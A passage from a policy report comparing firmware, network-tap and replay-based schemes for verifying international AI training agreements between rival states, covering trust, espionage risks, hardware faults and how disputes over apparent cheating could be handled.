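| Use on existing chips | Only chips with suitable security features | Yes | Yes, if training is exactly repeatable |
| What both sides must trust | The chip, its maker, the signing key and its physical protection | Optical parts, enclosures and physical monitoring | The mathematics, a public checking program and the record of network traffic |
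| What it detects | Forbidden training on monitored chips, even if the results stay inside | Results that leave the building without a true explanation | A declared run that broke its declared rules |
| What it discloses | Hashes, and test results from a neutral site | Hashes, and a minimal result after each challenge | Hashes, declared limits, and the model's approximate size and number of layers |

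For two rival states, the cable system handles the problem of trust best, and it could be ready before special-purpose chips. Firmware's one large advantage over the cable system is that it can record a training run whose results never leave the building.

### Guards, foreign equipment and secrets

A state that won't trust its rival's chips has to accept its rival's people and equipment instead. Cankaya's system needs constant monitoring of who enters a data centre and what they touch. The verifier would install taps on the cables and sensors to detect hidden radio or sound signals. Engineers would also have to filter the power lines to stop the prover from sending signals through them.

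Governments may find this harder to accept than a firmware update. The US government has paid smaller telephone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks, so it would be very reluctant to allow Chinese taps in its leading AI data centres. China would have similar objections to American taps. Mixed teams of guards who could watch each other might reduce the fear of spying, but not the political embarrassment. Access to military sites would be harder still to negotiate, and exempting them would leave the same loophole as exempting them from trusted firmware.

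The prover also needs much stronger protection in the sealed room than the verifier needs on the cables. A prover that leaks a few bits over the cables gains little, but the verifier's computer in the sealed room works directly on weights and training data, and Cankaya warns that even a handful of leaked bits could matter. The verifier could program that computer to give a wrong answer so that a result is blocked from leaving, and each such fault could leak one bit. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

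Even hashes can reveal secrets if they cover too little data. A model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and look up what the model had written. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets.

The stored traffic is itself a risk, because a year's records would include users' private conversations with AI models and would attract criminals and spies with no interest in the treaty. The prover could delete the records sooner, but the verifier would then have less time to request them.

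None of these designs can detect an undeclared data centre, so they all still need a register of chips or good intelligence.

### Fault or violation

When a check fails, the two sides have to decide whether someone cheated. If the prover can't produce the original data, or the data don't match the hash, Cankaya would count the challenge as failed. If the data match but the replay gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the computation, or a technical fault may have caused the difference. If the computers in the sealed room produce different results from each other, the problem may lie in the room itself.

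Chips occasionally produce wrong results by accident without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. They list distinguishing these errors from deliberate changes as an open problem, because a clever cheater could imitate the normal pattern of faults.

Suppose that one honest record in 100,000 fails its replay, and the verifier checks 3,000 records a day. About 11 honest records would fail each year. A prover that falsified one record in 1,000 would add about 1,100 failures, too many to attribute to chance, but one that falsified one in 100,000 would add only about 11 and could blame them all on faulty hardware. The verifier should therefore pay more attention to the rate of failures, and to whether they cluster in particular machines or jobs, than to any single failure.

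Exact replay would make innocent failures rarer. Cankaya does not specify how to investigate those that remain. An investigation could start with a second replay on different equipment, continue with checks on neighbouring records, and end with an inspection of the machine. Each stage would reveal more of the prover's secrets, so the prover would want a high threshold for moving to the later ones.

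Engineers can narrow the dispute but not settle it. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. New START had a commission in which American and Russian officials could discuss questions about compliance. An AI agreement would need a similar body that could meet within days, because a suspicious training run might finish before slower talks began.

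### Firmware reports as supporting evidence

A verifier could also combine the designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends several largely independent layers of checks, including security features in chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Defeating one layer would not necessarily defeat the others. On-chip features could give the most complete view of what a chip does, while network taps could work even if the chips have poor security.

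Firmware would be most useful for detecting work that stayed inside the building. If a chip's snapshots showed weights that didn't belong to any declared model, inspectors would know where to look, even if nothing suspicious had passed through the cables. Ansari judges the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state to be still substantial but narrowing, so this evidence may become stronger over time.

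Firmware on a rival's chips can give a verifier reason to suspect a violation, but it can't rule one out. If an American chip in an American data centre reported no forbidden training runs, China would learn little, because the maker might have rigged the report. If the same chip reported a forbidden run, China would have good reason to take it seriously, because an American company is unlikely to have faked evidence against its own country.

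Firmware could automatically record which software a chip was running and how many requests it processed together, both of which are needed for the replay in the sealed room. The verifier wouldn't have to trust these records, because the replay would usually fail if they were false. But a prover accused of cheating would benefit from a false report of a hardware fault, so the verifier should give such a report weight only if it has reason to trust the chip's maker, as the United States might with Nvidia chips in China.

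Adding firmware would bring back some of the political difficulties that the cable system avoids, such as the fear that an update contains a hidden function. Governments could limit these difficulties by making the firmware optional and restricting it to recording. Owners that installed it might face fewer random challenges or shorter investigations. But the verifier should never excuse a failed challenge because of a clean firmware report, since it would then be relying on the chip again.
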